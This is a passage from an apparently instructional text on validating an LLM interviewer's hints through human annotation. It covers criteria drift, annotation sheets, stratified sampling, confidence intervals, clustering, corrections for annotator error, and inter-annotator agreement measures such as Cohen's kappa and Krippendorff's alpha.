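Even good criteria tend to change once people start using them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a model's attempts to extract entity names from tweets. Grading led the practitioners to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and to reinterpret existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

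Two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity had to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad grades to outputs they didn't believe were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Three participants found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind for one overall verdict and wanted to grade each criterion separately.

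These people were working out their own preferences, so annotators with a written rubric might drift less. But their standards could still easily drift when they judge hints. An annotator may mark the first hint that names the required formula as a failure, then see 20 more like it and start to regard them as normal. If annotators see all of one interviewer's messages first, they would then judge the later interviewers more leniently.

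A pilot round can catch some problems with the criteria. Maurya and colleagues had all four annotators label the same eight dialogues and review the guidelines before the main work, and nobody found a criterion missing or redundant. If a problem appears later, the evaluator can revise the rule and have annotators relabel the earlier messages. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because they depend partly on the outputs people have seen. Evaluating a new interviewer that makes new kinds of mistakes may therefore require revised criteria as well as a new sample.

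The reason for changing a rule matters. Adding "a formula counts as part of the answer" clarifies the rule, but allowing formulas because the interviewer keeps supplying them lowers the standard to fit the model under test.

### Hints with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements remain even when all annotators understand the rules. Suppose the interviewee answers 4*y* and the interviewer asks, "How many times heavier than the recipe's cake are your two cakes together?" The question sets up the decisive step and leaves the interviewee only to divide ten by two, though it doesn't state the answer. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether this is answer leakage, and one might find both labels defensible.

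*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when some of its items have more than one reasonable rating. It compares forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with response sets, where a rater selects every option that seems reasonable. Forced-choice labels mix real differences of interpretation with lapses of attention and with raters' habits in choosing between two reasonable options.

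These habits can have a large effect. Suppose 60% of annotators think only "no leakage" is reasonable for the hint above, and the other 40% find both labels reasonable. If *f* is the probability that someone in the second group picks "no leakage" when forced to choose, the expected share of "no leakage" labels, leaving aside lapses of attention, is

0.6 + 0.4*f*.

The share is 60% if these annotators always report leakage to be safe, and 100% if they always give the interviewer the benefit of the doubt, even though their opinions of the hint are the same in both cases.

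Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "Maybe" option for annotators to choose whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. LLM judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Recording doubt can therefore be worth the effort if the labels will later serve as a standard for an automatic checker.

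"Maybe" in this sense differs from "partly", as when a hint clearly reveals half of the solution, and from "I can't tell", as when an annotator lacks the program needed to check the hint. If one middle option covers all three, nobody can tell afterwards which one an annotator meant.

### A sample instruction sheet for the feedback stage

This sheet is for mathematics interviews in which the interviewer may point to a faulty step.

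Before labeling, annotators should read the question and the conversation up to the hint. They should decide whether the interviewee's last answer is correct before opening the reference solution, and accept any valid method. If they think the reference solution is wrong, they should flag it and stop.

**Answer each question separately** with *yes*, *no*, *both defensible* or *cannot tell*.

1. Did the interviewee make the error that the hint addresses?
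2. Is everything in the hint true?
3. Does the interviewee still have to work out the answer? Choose *no* if the hint contains a final answer, right or wrong, or a calculation that the interviewee only has to copy.
4. Does the hint give the interviewee something specific to check or do?
5. Does the hint add anything to earlier hints?

**Examples**, for an interviewee that answered 4*y* when the correct answer is 5*y*, with no earlier hints:

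| Hint | Labels |
|---|---|
| "Check the number by which you multiplied *y*." | *Yes* to all five |
| "Good try, but the answer is 5*y*." | *No* to question 3 |
| "Something is wrong. Try again." | *No* to questions 1 and 4 |
| "How many times heavier than the recipe's cake are your two cakes together?" | *Both defensible* for question 3 |

A hint's overall label is *appropriate* if all five answers are *yes* and *inappropriate* if any is *no*. Otherwise, the annotator labels the hint *unresolved* and explains why in one sentence.

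If a rule seems wrong, annotators should write a note and keep applying the rule. The coordinator will decide whether to change it, and if it changes, the annotators will relabel the earlier hints too.

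## Sampling interviewer turns and calculating the rates

The appropriateness rate is easy to calculate once annotators have filled in the instruction sheet. If some hints are unresolved, the rate becomes a range. For example, with 80 hints appropriate, 12 inappropriate and 8 unresolved, it is 80% if the unresolved hints all count as failures and 88% if they all count as passes. Misleading rates come more often from a poor choice of turns, or from treating a hundred labels as if they gave the exact rate, than from errors in the calculation.

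### Choosing which turns to label

The simplest design is to list every turn the interviewer sent and pick some at random. The sample represents that set of interviews fairly, but it may contain more turns from interviews with weaker models, which need more hints. With GPT-4o interviewing on 500 MATH questions, Kim and colleagues report first-attempt scores (Score@1) of 8.2% for GPT-3.5 and 44.4% for GPT-4o as interviewees. These scores imply about 459 first hints for GPT-3.5 and 278 for GPT-4o. Their second-attempt scores, 23.6% and 56.6%, imply about 382 and 217 second hints. In a random draw from all these hints, about 63% would come from interviews with GPT-3.5. The resulting rate might not hold for an evaluator who tests only strong models, whose mistakes may be harder to explain in a hint.

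The usual solution is to divide the turns into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. The most important division is by stage, since the rates for feedback and follow-up questions differ so much. The turns should also be divided by task, because the interviewer gets different prompts for mathematics and science. Within the feedback stage, the evaluator should separate first hints from later ones. A first hint can't repeat an earlier one, and Kim and colleagues prompt the interviewer to give more specific hints as the interview goes on, which probably makes later hints more likely to leak the answer.

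The last stratum is the interviewee's ability. Kim and colleagues used four interviewees of varying ability for their human check but published one rate per interviewer and stage, so readers can't calculate the rate for a different mix of abilities.

Suppose an interviewer's hints are appropriate 95% of the time with strong interviewees and 75% of the time with weak ones. A sample with equal numbers of each gives a pooled rate of 85%. If weak interviewees receive 80% of the hints in the real evaluation, the rate there is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79%. In general,

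R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where r_k is the rate in stratum k and w_k is that stratum's share of the turns the evaluator cares about. An evaluator can label as many turns as they like from a rare stratum, provided that they use these weights afterwards.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) reports results from such a design. An automatic checker voted eight times on each proof, and human annotators then labelled 150 proofs at each of several counts of favourable votes. They accepted 91.3% of the proofs with eight favourable votes and 68.4% of those with seven. The plain average of these two rates is about 80%. Weighting the rates by each group's share of all proofs, 42.3% and 7.8% respectively, gives a combined rate of about 88%.

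### Answers the interviewer wrongly accepted

A sample of feedback turns leaves out the wrong answers that the interviewer accepted, and weighting can't correct for this. If the interviewer catches 100 of 200 wrong answers and writes appropriate hints for 86 of those 100, the feedback rate is 86%, but only 43% of all the wrong answers received an appropriate response.

The remedy is to have annotators grade a sample of accepted answers too. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) describes a simple version of this check for an automatic grader. For each combination of five datasets and two answering models, the researchers drew 20 answers that the grader had marked correct and 20 that it had marked incorrect, 400 in total. Two annotators compared them with the reference answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, which can sway an annotator. *Do LLM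 Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) lists as a weakness of its own check that the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

Suppose an interviewer grades 1,000 first answers, rejecting 400 and accepting 600, and annotators check 100 from each group. They find that 90 of the rejected answers they checked and 5 of the accepted ones are wrong. Scaled up to all 1,000 answers, that is an estimated 360 wrong answers caught and 30 missed, so the interviewer missed about 8% of the wrong answers (30 out of 390). This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors. The share of accepted answers that are wrong could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which would put the miss rate between about 3% and 16%.

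Errors among accepted answers can be rarer still. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked an LLM judge on legal questions against human raters. Both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge accepted another 0.9% that the raters rejected, and rejected 10.8% that they accepted. So the raters disagreed with only about 1.4% of the judge's acceptances, but with 28% of its rejections. The judge's main fault was strictness, which the researchers could establish only because they had checked both accepted and rejected answers.

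In other systems, most of the problems are in the output that the checker passes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated assistant that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations, but the system's automatic quality gate flagged none of them, so a sample of only flagged conversations would have been empty. Only crashes and a few fixed tests could trigger the gate, which did not use the quality scores from the system's LLM judge.

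If errors among accepted answers are rare, it makes sense to oversample the answers where they are likely. One option is to ask the interviewer how confident it is in each grade and sample more of the low-confidence ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was badly calibrated, meaning it didn't match how often they were right, but still useful for forming strata. The evaluator also needs to sample some confidently accepted answers, or errors among them will go undetected.

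### Sessions or turns: the example of CLUE

In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had participants chat with one of six language models. CLUE, an interviewer running on GPT-4o, then interviewed them about the experience. The researchers collected 1,989 sessions and kept 1,206 after an automatic filter removed incomplete and low-quality ones.

To check the interviewer, they hand-labelled either 120 whole sessions or 180 single turns, drawn at random for each of the six models. It is unclear from their description whether 120 is the total (20 sessions per model) or the number for each model. Either way, they stratified the sample by the model the participant had just used. Two annotators labelled a quarter of the data.

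Liu and colleagues sampled whole sessions, which let them measure whether the interviewer covered every topic it was supposed to. It asked for general thoughts in 89.9% of sessions but about credibility in only 37.3%. Someone reading isolated turns might have approved every one without noticing that credibility was often missing.

The filter removed sessions in which people didn't finish the interview or gave answers that made no sense. If Liu and colleagues drew their sample from the remaining sessions, as seems likely, it would underrepresent interviews in which CLUE confused people or made them give up. Evaluators of language models can avoid this bias by sampling before they discard interviews that crashed or ended early.

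### The uncertainty in one rate

Even a perfectly random sample gives a slightly different rate each time. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook version for a rate p̂ from N labels is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N).

The confidence interval formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. With few labels, the approximation can be poor. If all 20 follow-up questions in a sample are labeled appropriate, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 labels can't rule out that the interviewer sometimes asks inappropriate questions.

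Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations where they knew the true rate. With 100 observations, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. That is a modest shortfall, but avoiding it costs nothing. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has the following centre and half-width, with z = 1.96 for 95%:

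centre = (p̂ + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N)

The interval's centre is a little closer to 50% than the observed rate is, and the interval never goes below 0% or above 100%. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

GPT-4o's feedback rate of 85.8% corresponds to 139 appropriate turns out of 162. The centre of the interval is (0.858 + 0.0119) / 1.0237 = 0.850 and the half-width is 0.054, so the interval runs from 79.6% to 90.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, with 75 appropriate turns out of 102, the interval runs from 64.2% to 81.1%.

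### Comparing two interviewers

These two intervals overlap between 79.6% and 81.1%, but requiring no overlap is too strict a test of whether the rates differ. For the rates to be equal, GPT-4o's sample would have to be unusually good and Llama's unusually poor, which is less likely than either alone.

It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula, which combines the standard errors (SE) of the two rates:

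SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The standard errors are 2.7 points for GPT-4o and 4.4 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the standard error of the difference is 5.2 points. The observed difference is 12.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 points (12.3 ± 10.1). The interval excludes zero, so GPT-4o is probably better at feedback, but its advantage could be trivial or very large.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison for small samples. The evaluator draws many plausible values for each interviewer's true rate, given its labels, and finds how often one interviewer's rate exceeds the other's. With the label counts here and no prior preference between rates, GPT-4o does better in about 99% of draws. This looks more decisive than the range of 2 to 22 points because it measures only how likely GPT-4o is to be better, not how much better it is.

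A paired design can give a sharper result from the same number of labels. The evaluator takes, say, 100 stored wrong answers and has both interviewers write a hint for each. Some answers are hard for any interviewer to diagnose, and this shared difficulty largely cancels out in the comparison. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of labels, Miller's formula becomes

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

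With rates of 86% and 74% and *r* = 0.3, pairing narrows the interval for the difference from 12 ± 11 points to 12 ± 9. But exact pairing works only for the first hint, because the interviewee's next answer depends on which hint it received.

### Turns from the same interview

All of these intervals assume that the labels are independent, but labels for turns from the same interview usually aren't. If the interviewer misinterprets the reference solution, all its hints about that question may be wrong. Three bad hints with one cause are weaker evidence of the interviewer's general error rate than three bad hints from different interviews.

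Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if two turns from the same interview are no more alike than turns from different ones, and 1 if all turns in an interview always get the same label. With m turns from each interview, clustering multiplies the variance of the rate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of turns divided by the design effect. With three turns per interview and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so GPT-4o's 162 turns carry as much information as about 81 independent ones, and its interval widens to about 77–92%. If the design effect is also 2 for Llama-3.1-70B, the interval for the difference becomes −2 to 27 points, and there is no longer clear evidence that GPT-4o is better at feedback. The interval includes zero for any design effect above about 1.5.

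Kim and colleagues don't report how many turns they took from each interview, so nobody can calculate the real design effect. They do report evidence that errors cluster. If errors were independent, they expected the share of interviews with correct feedback throughout to fall by about 9% by the second turn and 18% by the third, but it fell by 1.6% and 4%. If feedback is correct in 90% of turns, which fits their expected figures, the fall at the second turn implies a ρ of roughly 0.8. This is a rough estimate, because interviews that ended after one hint may have been counted as correct at the second turn too, which would also make the fall look small. But it suggests that 0.5 is not a pessimistic guess.

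Correlations in other evaluations vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the design effect on real results. For a set of school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template, ρ was 0.74. Scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same software repository, ρ was only about 0.04. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use a value from another kind of task without checking it.

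Labelling only one turn per interview avoids the problem within interviews, and is probably the best choice when interviews take little effort to produce and labels take a lot. But different interviewees may still have received the same seed question. If four models all have trouble with a question because its reference solution is faulty, the same error can appear in all four interviews. The cluster should then be the seed question, with every turn about it counted together.

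When several turns per cluster are unavoidable, the evaluator can estimate the effect from the labels themselves. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add to the ordinary variance a term for how often labels in the same cluster deviate from the average in the same direction:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different turns i and j in the same cluster. Here s is 1 for an appropriate turn and 0 for an inappropriate one, s̄ is the overall rate and n is the number of turns. This adjustment made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

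The method needs a fair number of clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' small-sample simulations, intervals based on clustered standard errors still missed the true value too often, while a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well. Qiu found that resampling whole clusters failed completely when all 40 tasks came from a single repository, because one cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. Multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of a design effect estimated from separate pilot data worked much better, and 94–95% of the resulting intervals contained the true score on the programming tasks. For an interviewer check, a pilot of 50 interviews with two or three labelled turns each could give a rough first estimate of ρ.

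### How many turns to label

To estimate a rate near p to within ±d with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent turns, multiplied by the design effect if the turns are clustered.

| Precision | Rate near 85% | Rate near 50% | Rate near 85%, design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | 97 | 98 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 385 | 392 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 1,068 | 1,089 |
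| ±2 points | 1,225 | 2,401 | 2,450 |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels. Kim and colleagues' samples of 100 to 162 turns are therefore a reasonable compromise for a small team, but they can't support a claim that depends on a difference of a few percentage points.

The numbers apply to each rate the evaluator wants to report separately. Dividing the feedback stage by two tasks, three turn numbers and four interviewees makes 24 groups. Ten labels per group would add up to 240 labels, and if eight of the ten hints in a group were appropriate, the interval would still run from 49% to 94%. It is better to use many strata to get a balanced sample and then report rates for only a few large groups.

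Comparing two interviewers' rates takes larger samples than estimating a single rate. Miller recommends a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 86% and 74%, each interviewer needs about 165 independent turns. For the difference between 90% and 85%, each needs about 680. An evaluator with only 100 labels per interviewer is unlikely to distinguish two good interviewers.

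### Correcting for annotators' mistakes

More labels don't correct annotators' systematic mistakes. Suppose annotators pass 95% of appropriate hints (their sensitivity) and fail 80% of inappropriate ones (their specificity). If 900 of 1,000 hints are appropriate, the annotators pass 855 of those and 20 of the 100 inappropriate ones, so they report a rate of 87.5% instead of the true 90%.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, reverses this calculation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, but the same formula works for people:

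true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.675 / 0.75 = 90%. With the same invented error rates, GPT-4o's feedback rate would rise from 85.8% to 87.7%, while Llama-3.1-70B's would fall from 73.5% to 71.4%. The correction raises the rate when the true rate is above 80%, because these annotators then wrongly fail more hints than they wrongly pass. At 80% the two kinds of mistake cancel out, and below that wrong passes are more common, so the correction lowers the rate.

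The correction widens the gap between the two models from 12.3 to 16.4 points. If annotators make mistakes at the same rates with both interviewers, those mistakes make the interviewers look more alike than they are. But a stronger model's bad hints may be better written and harder to spot, so specificity could be lower for its hints. Applying the same correction to both models would then make the stronger one look better than it is and could exaggerate the gap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are constant across the whole dataset, and lists this as a limitation of its correction.

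The evaluator must also estimate the annotators' error rates, usually by having experts carefully label a smaller set of turns and agree on the right answers. These estimates are uncertain too. If the sensitivity of 95% came from 100 appropriate hints and the specificity of 80% from 40 inappropriate ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives GPT-4o a corrected rate of 87.7% ± 9.0 points, compared with 85.8% ± 5.4 points before correction. The correction moves the estimate by only 2 points but makes it much less precise.

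With very few expert labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one dataset came from three labels, and three of that dataset's four corrected rates fell below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either one change the result greatly. Annotators that unreliable need better instructions, because a formula can't recover information missing from their labels.

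Most small checks should report the uncorrected rate first, with a suitable interval, and then the corrected rate if the evaluator has enough expert labels. One interval can account for both clustering and annotator error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this for comparisons of peer reviews by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. For an interviewer check, the evaluator would resample whole interviews, or whole groups of interviews that share a seed question.

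## Choosing annotators and measuring their agreement

A formula can only partly correct for annotators' mistakes, so it is better to choose annotators who make few mistakes and have them work under conditions that don't bias their labels. Agreement statistics can then measure how consistent the labels are, although a single coefficient is easy to misread when most labels are the same.

### Authors, hired annotators and experts

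Authors are the obvious annotators for a small team because they know the interviewer's prompts and need little training. But they want their method to work. Kim and colleagues labelled the turns themselves, and they cite an accuracy of "about 90%" to support their choice of GPT-4o. Even an honest author may give borderline hints the benefit of the doubt, and in a sample of 162 hints, ten such decisions raise the rate by about six percentage points.

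Hired annotators have no stake in the result, but they may have a reason to work fast. An annotator who marks every hint "appropriate" without reading it will be right about 86% of the time on GPT-4o's feedback but will find none of the bad hints.

Domain experts can judge whether a hint on a difficult subject is true, but their labels still need checking because experts can disagree a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans. Each sorted the same patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for only 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. The Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 of the Winnipeg patients as certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist classed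 44. If only one of them had labelled the records, the results would have depended heavily on which one.

Most small checks probably work best when the authors write the criteria and run the pilot, and outsiders who can solve the questions do the labelling. If the authors have to label the turns themselves, outsiders should relabel a random sample. Kim and colleagues don't say whether their two additional annotators came from outside the project.

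### Blinding and independent labels

An annotator who knows that a hint came from the smallest model may look harder for mistakes. To prevent this, the evaluator can remove the interviewers' names and shuffle all their turns together. Kim and colleagues don't mention this step when they describe the labelling. Annotators may still recognise a model by its style, so a useful check is to ask them at the end to guess which interviewer wrote each of a few turns. With three interviewers, they should be right about a third of the time if the blinding worked.

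Blinding protects the comparison between interviewers, but blinded authors can still be generous to all of them. If they pass every borderline hint, the pass rates they report will be too high.

Annotators should also label without seeing each other's labels or their own earlier ones. The two neurologists reviewed the records of patients they had already examined, but could not see their first diagnoses.

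In *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026), two senior domain experts independently checked an LLM judge. The judge scored the output of a system in which language models correct and extend descriptions of biological pathways, which are chains of reactions in living things. The experts worked from the same prompt as the judge and never saw its labels or each other's.

In the first task, the experts decided whether an error planted in a pathway remained after the system tried to repair it. They labelled 20 cases covering different error types, difficulty levels and pathways. Their agreement was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. When two people give yes-or-no labels to 20 cases, alpha can be 0.90 only if they disagree on exactly one, and a second disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.80. Dobrowolska and colleagues rightly call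 the result a sanity check rather than a precise estimate. They stopped at 20 because the experts had limited time and had to read a whole pathway for each label. Experts who label hints face a similar problem, since they have to read the conversation first.

In the second task, the same experts judged 27 reaction steps on four criteria. Alpha was 0.93 for whether the right input molecules appeared, 0.85 for the direction of the reaction, 0.76 for its type and 0.63 for the output molecules. An average alone would have hidden these differences. A validation of an LLM interviewer should likewise report agreement separately for each question on the annotators' sheet.

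The protocol doesn't mention hiding which system produced each pathway. Hiding this matters when one of the systems is the researchers' own, so an interviewer check should hide both the interviewer's identity and the other annotators' labels from each annotator.

### Settling disagreements

Dobrowolska and colleagues counted an error as present only when both experts flagged it. The experts disagreed on one case in the first task. The published coefficients imply that only the second expert saw a remaining error, so the case counted as a successful repair.

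In interviews, this rule would count a hint as bad only if every annotator marked it as bad. If two annotators each catch 80% of the bad hints and miss the rest independently, both will catch only 64%. The rule would therefore make the interviewer look better than it does in either annotator's ratings alone.

A majority vote among three such annotators would catch about 90% of the bad hints. But voting only helps when most annotators can see the mistake. If each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle algebraic error in a hint, the majority will notice it only 35% of the time, less often than one annotator working alone.

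Discussion can help annotators catch subtle errors because whoever notices one can show it to the others. But people may give way to whoever is most senior or most stubborn. For example, a student who labels hints alongside a supervisor may be reluctant to keep disagreeing.

A sensible compromise is to save each annotator's independent labels, calculate agreement from those, and then have the annotators discuss only the turns they labeled differently, still without revealing the interviewer. The evaluator should report the appropriateness rate before and after the discussion. Agreement calculated after the discussion is not evidence of consistency, because the discussion was meant to make the labels match. Hints with more than one defensible label can stay unresolved.

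### Questions the annotators cannot solve

Trained annotators can solve many competition problems, but an evaluator may want to interview models about research questions that few people could answer. Annotators then can't judge the interviewee's answer before opening the reference solution, as instructed. They can only compare the two, and will probably reject some correct answers that use a different method. They may also agree with each other more than they would on competition problems, because they all rely on the same document.

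People who can't solve a problem can usually still tell whether a hint repeats an earlier one or states the final answer, but they can't reliably tell whether everything in the hint is true or whether the interviewee made the error it describes. Leakage can also be hard for them to judge when the hint doesn't state the answer. A layperson may read "Try counting the pairs in two ways" as vague encouragement, though it may give a mathematician the whole proof. It therefore makes sense for non-experts to label repetition in a large sample and for experts to label truth and leakage in a smaller one.

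The evaluator should report how often annotators answered "cannot tell". If they could judge only 70 of 100 hints, the rate for those 70 applies only to the hints that were easier to judge.

Even experts may be unable to settle some questions in a reasonable time. The different results for the four criteria in *Tiny Moves* show that experts can also label inconsistently when a criterion is hard to apply. Where possible, the evaluator should choose questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as an equation whose proposed solution an annotator can substitute back in. The annotator can then easily verify the grade, although judging a hint about the method may still require an expert.

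### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is percent agreement, or observed agreement:

A_o = number of turns given the same label / number of turns labelled by both annotators.

Percent agreement is easy to understand and always worth reporting, but annotators would sometimes agree even if they guessed. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrates this with a panel of doctors who judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of doctors agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If they had guessed, with "appropriate" and "inappropriate" equally likely, they would have agreed on 50%. If they had guessed "appropriate" 80% of the time, they would have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Without the share of cases rated appropriate, readers can't tell whether 60% or even 70% agreement is better than guessing.

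Jacob Cohen introduced kappa to deal with this in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). The formula is

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

where A_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. For two annotators A and B,

A_e = p_A(yes) × p_B(yes) + p_A(no) × p_B(no),

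where p_A(yes) is the share of turns that A labelled appropriate, and so on. The doctors' best result, 82.5%, would be a kappa of 0.65 if they had rated half of the cases appropriate and 0.45 if they had rated 80% appropriate.

Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, whereas Scott's pi, an older coefficient from 1955, pools them. *Kappa* (Di Eugenio and Glass, 2004) illustrates the difference with two coders who classify 150 uses of the word "okay" as accepting a proposal or merely acknowledging it. The coders agree on 125 uses in both of the paper's examples. In the first, one coder is consistently readier to choose "accept" and does so in all 25 disagreements. In the second, one coder chooses "accept" in 15 of the disagreements and the other does so in 10.

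Cohen's kappa is 0.672 in the first example and 0.664 in the second, so the coders score slightly better when one of them has a consistent bias. A commonly used threshold of 0.67 falls between the two kappa values. Scott's pi is 0.663 in both examples. In an interviewer check, a consistent difference in strictness between annotators is a problem the evaluator should fix, and comparing the annotators' pass rates will reveal it more directly than either coefficient.

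### More than two annotators or missing labels

Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two annotators in 1971. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out. It measures the agreement on each turn as the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label. With r annotators, of whom y said yes and n said no, this share is

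P = (y(y − 1) + n(n − 1)) / (r(r − 1)).

A_o is the average of P over all turns. Chance agreement, A_e = p(yes)² + p(no)², uses the pooled label shares. The rest of the kappa formula is the same.

Suppose three annotators label ten turns as pass or fail. All three pass seven of the turns and fail one. The other two turns each get two passes and one fail.

| Turns | Yes labels per turn | No labels per turn | P |
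|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The observed agreement is (7 + 1 + 2/3) / 10 = 0.867. Of the 30 labels, 25 are yes and 5 are no, so chance agreement is (25/30)² + (5/30)² = 0.722. Kappa is (0.867 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = 0.52. The annotators were unanimous on eight of the ten turns, but kappa is much lower than the observed agreement because only five labels were "no", and two of those were dissenting votes.

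Some researchers instead calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators and report the average, as *KIEval* did. Artstein and Poesio consider the generalised coefficients better practice. An average can also hide one annotator who disagrees with everyone else, so it helps to report the kappa for each pair as well.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation for any number of annotators and for several kinds of scale. When n labels include n_yes yes labels and n_no no labels,

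D_e = 2 × n_yes × n_no / (n(n − 1)).

In the ten-turn example, D_o is 1 − 0.867 = 0.133 and D_e is 2 × 25 × 5 / (30 × 29) = 0.287, so alpha is 0.54. Alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples, so the two are almost equal with several hundred labels.

Alpha can handle missing labels. If one annotator answers "cannot tell" on a turn that the other two passed, the other two labels still count, and alpha changes only from 0.54 to 0.53. But the missing labels may be the ones that would have shown disagreement. If the dissenting annotator on each of the two split turns had answered "cannot tell" instead of "no", alpha would have been 1, even though the annotators would have been less sure. The evaluator should therefore report the number of missing labels beside the coefficient.

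Alpha can also account for the distance between ratings. On a four-point scale of how well an interviewer adapts to answers, a 3 and a 4 are closer to agreement than a 1 and a 4. In one of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and some missing values, alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks, and 0.849 as equally spaced values. A paper has to state which version it used, since the choice can change alpha by about 0.1.

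| Measure | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any check, alongside another measure | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who label every turn | Falls when one label is rare |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more labels on every turn | Falls when one label is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, missing labels, rating scales | Falls when one label is rare |

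### When nearly every turn is appropriate

In the following two invented checks, two annotators agree on 90 of 100 hints:

| | Mostly appropriate | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 88 | 45 |
| Only A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail | 2 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

In the first check, each annotator passes 93 hints, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 87%. The annotators could exceed chance by at most 13 percentage points, and they exceed it by three. In the second check, chance agreement is 50%, and they exceed it by 40 of a possible 50 points.

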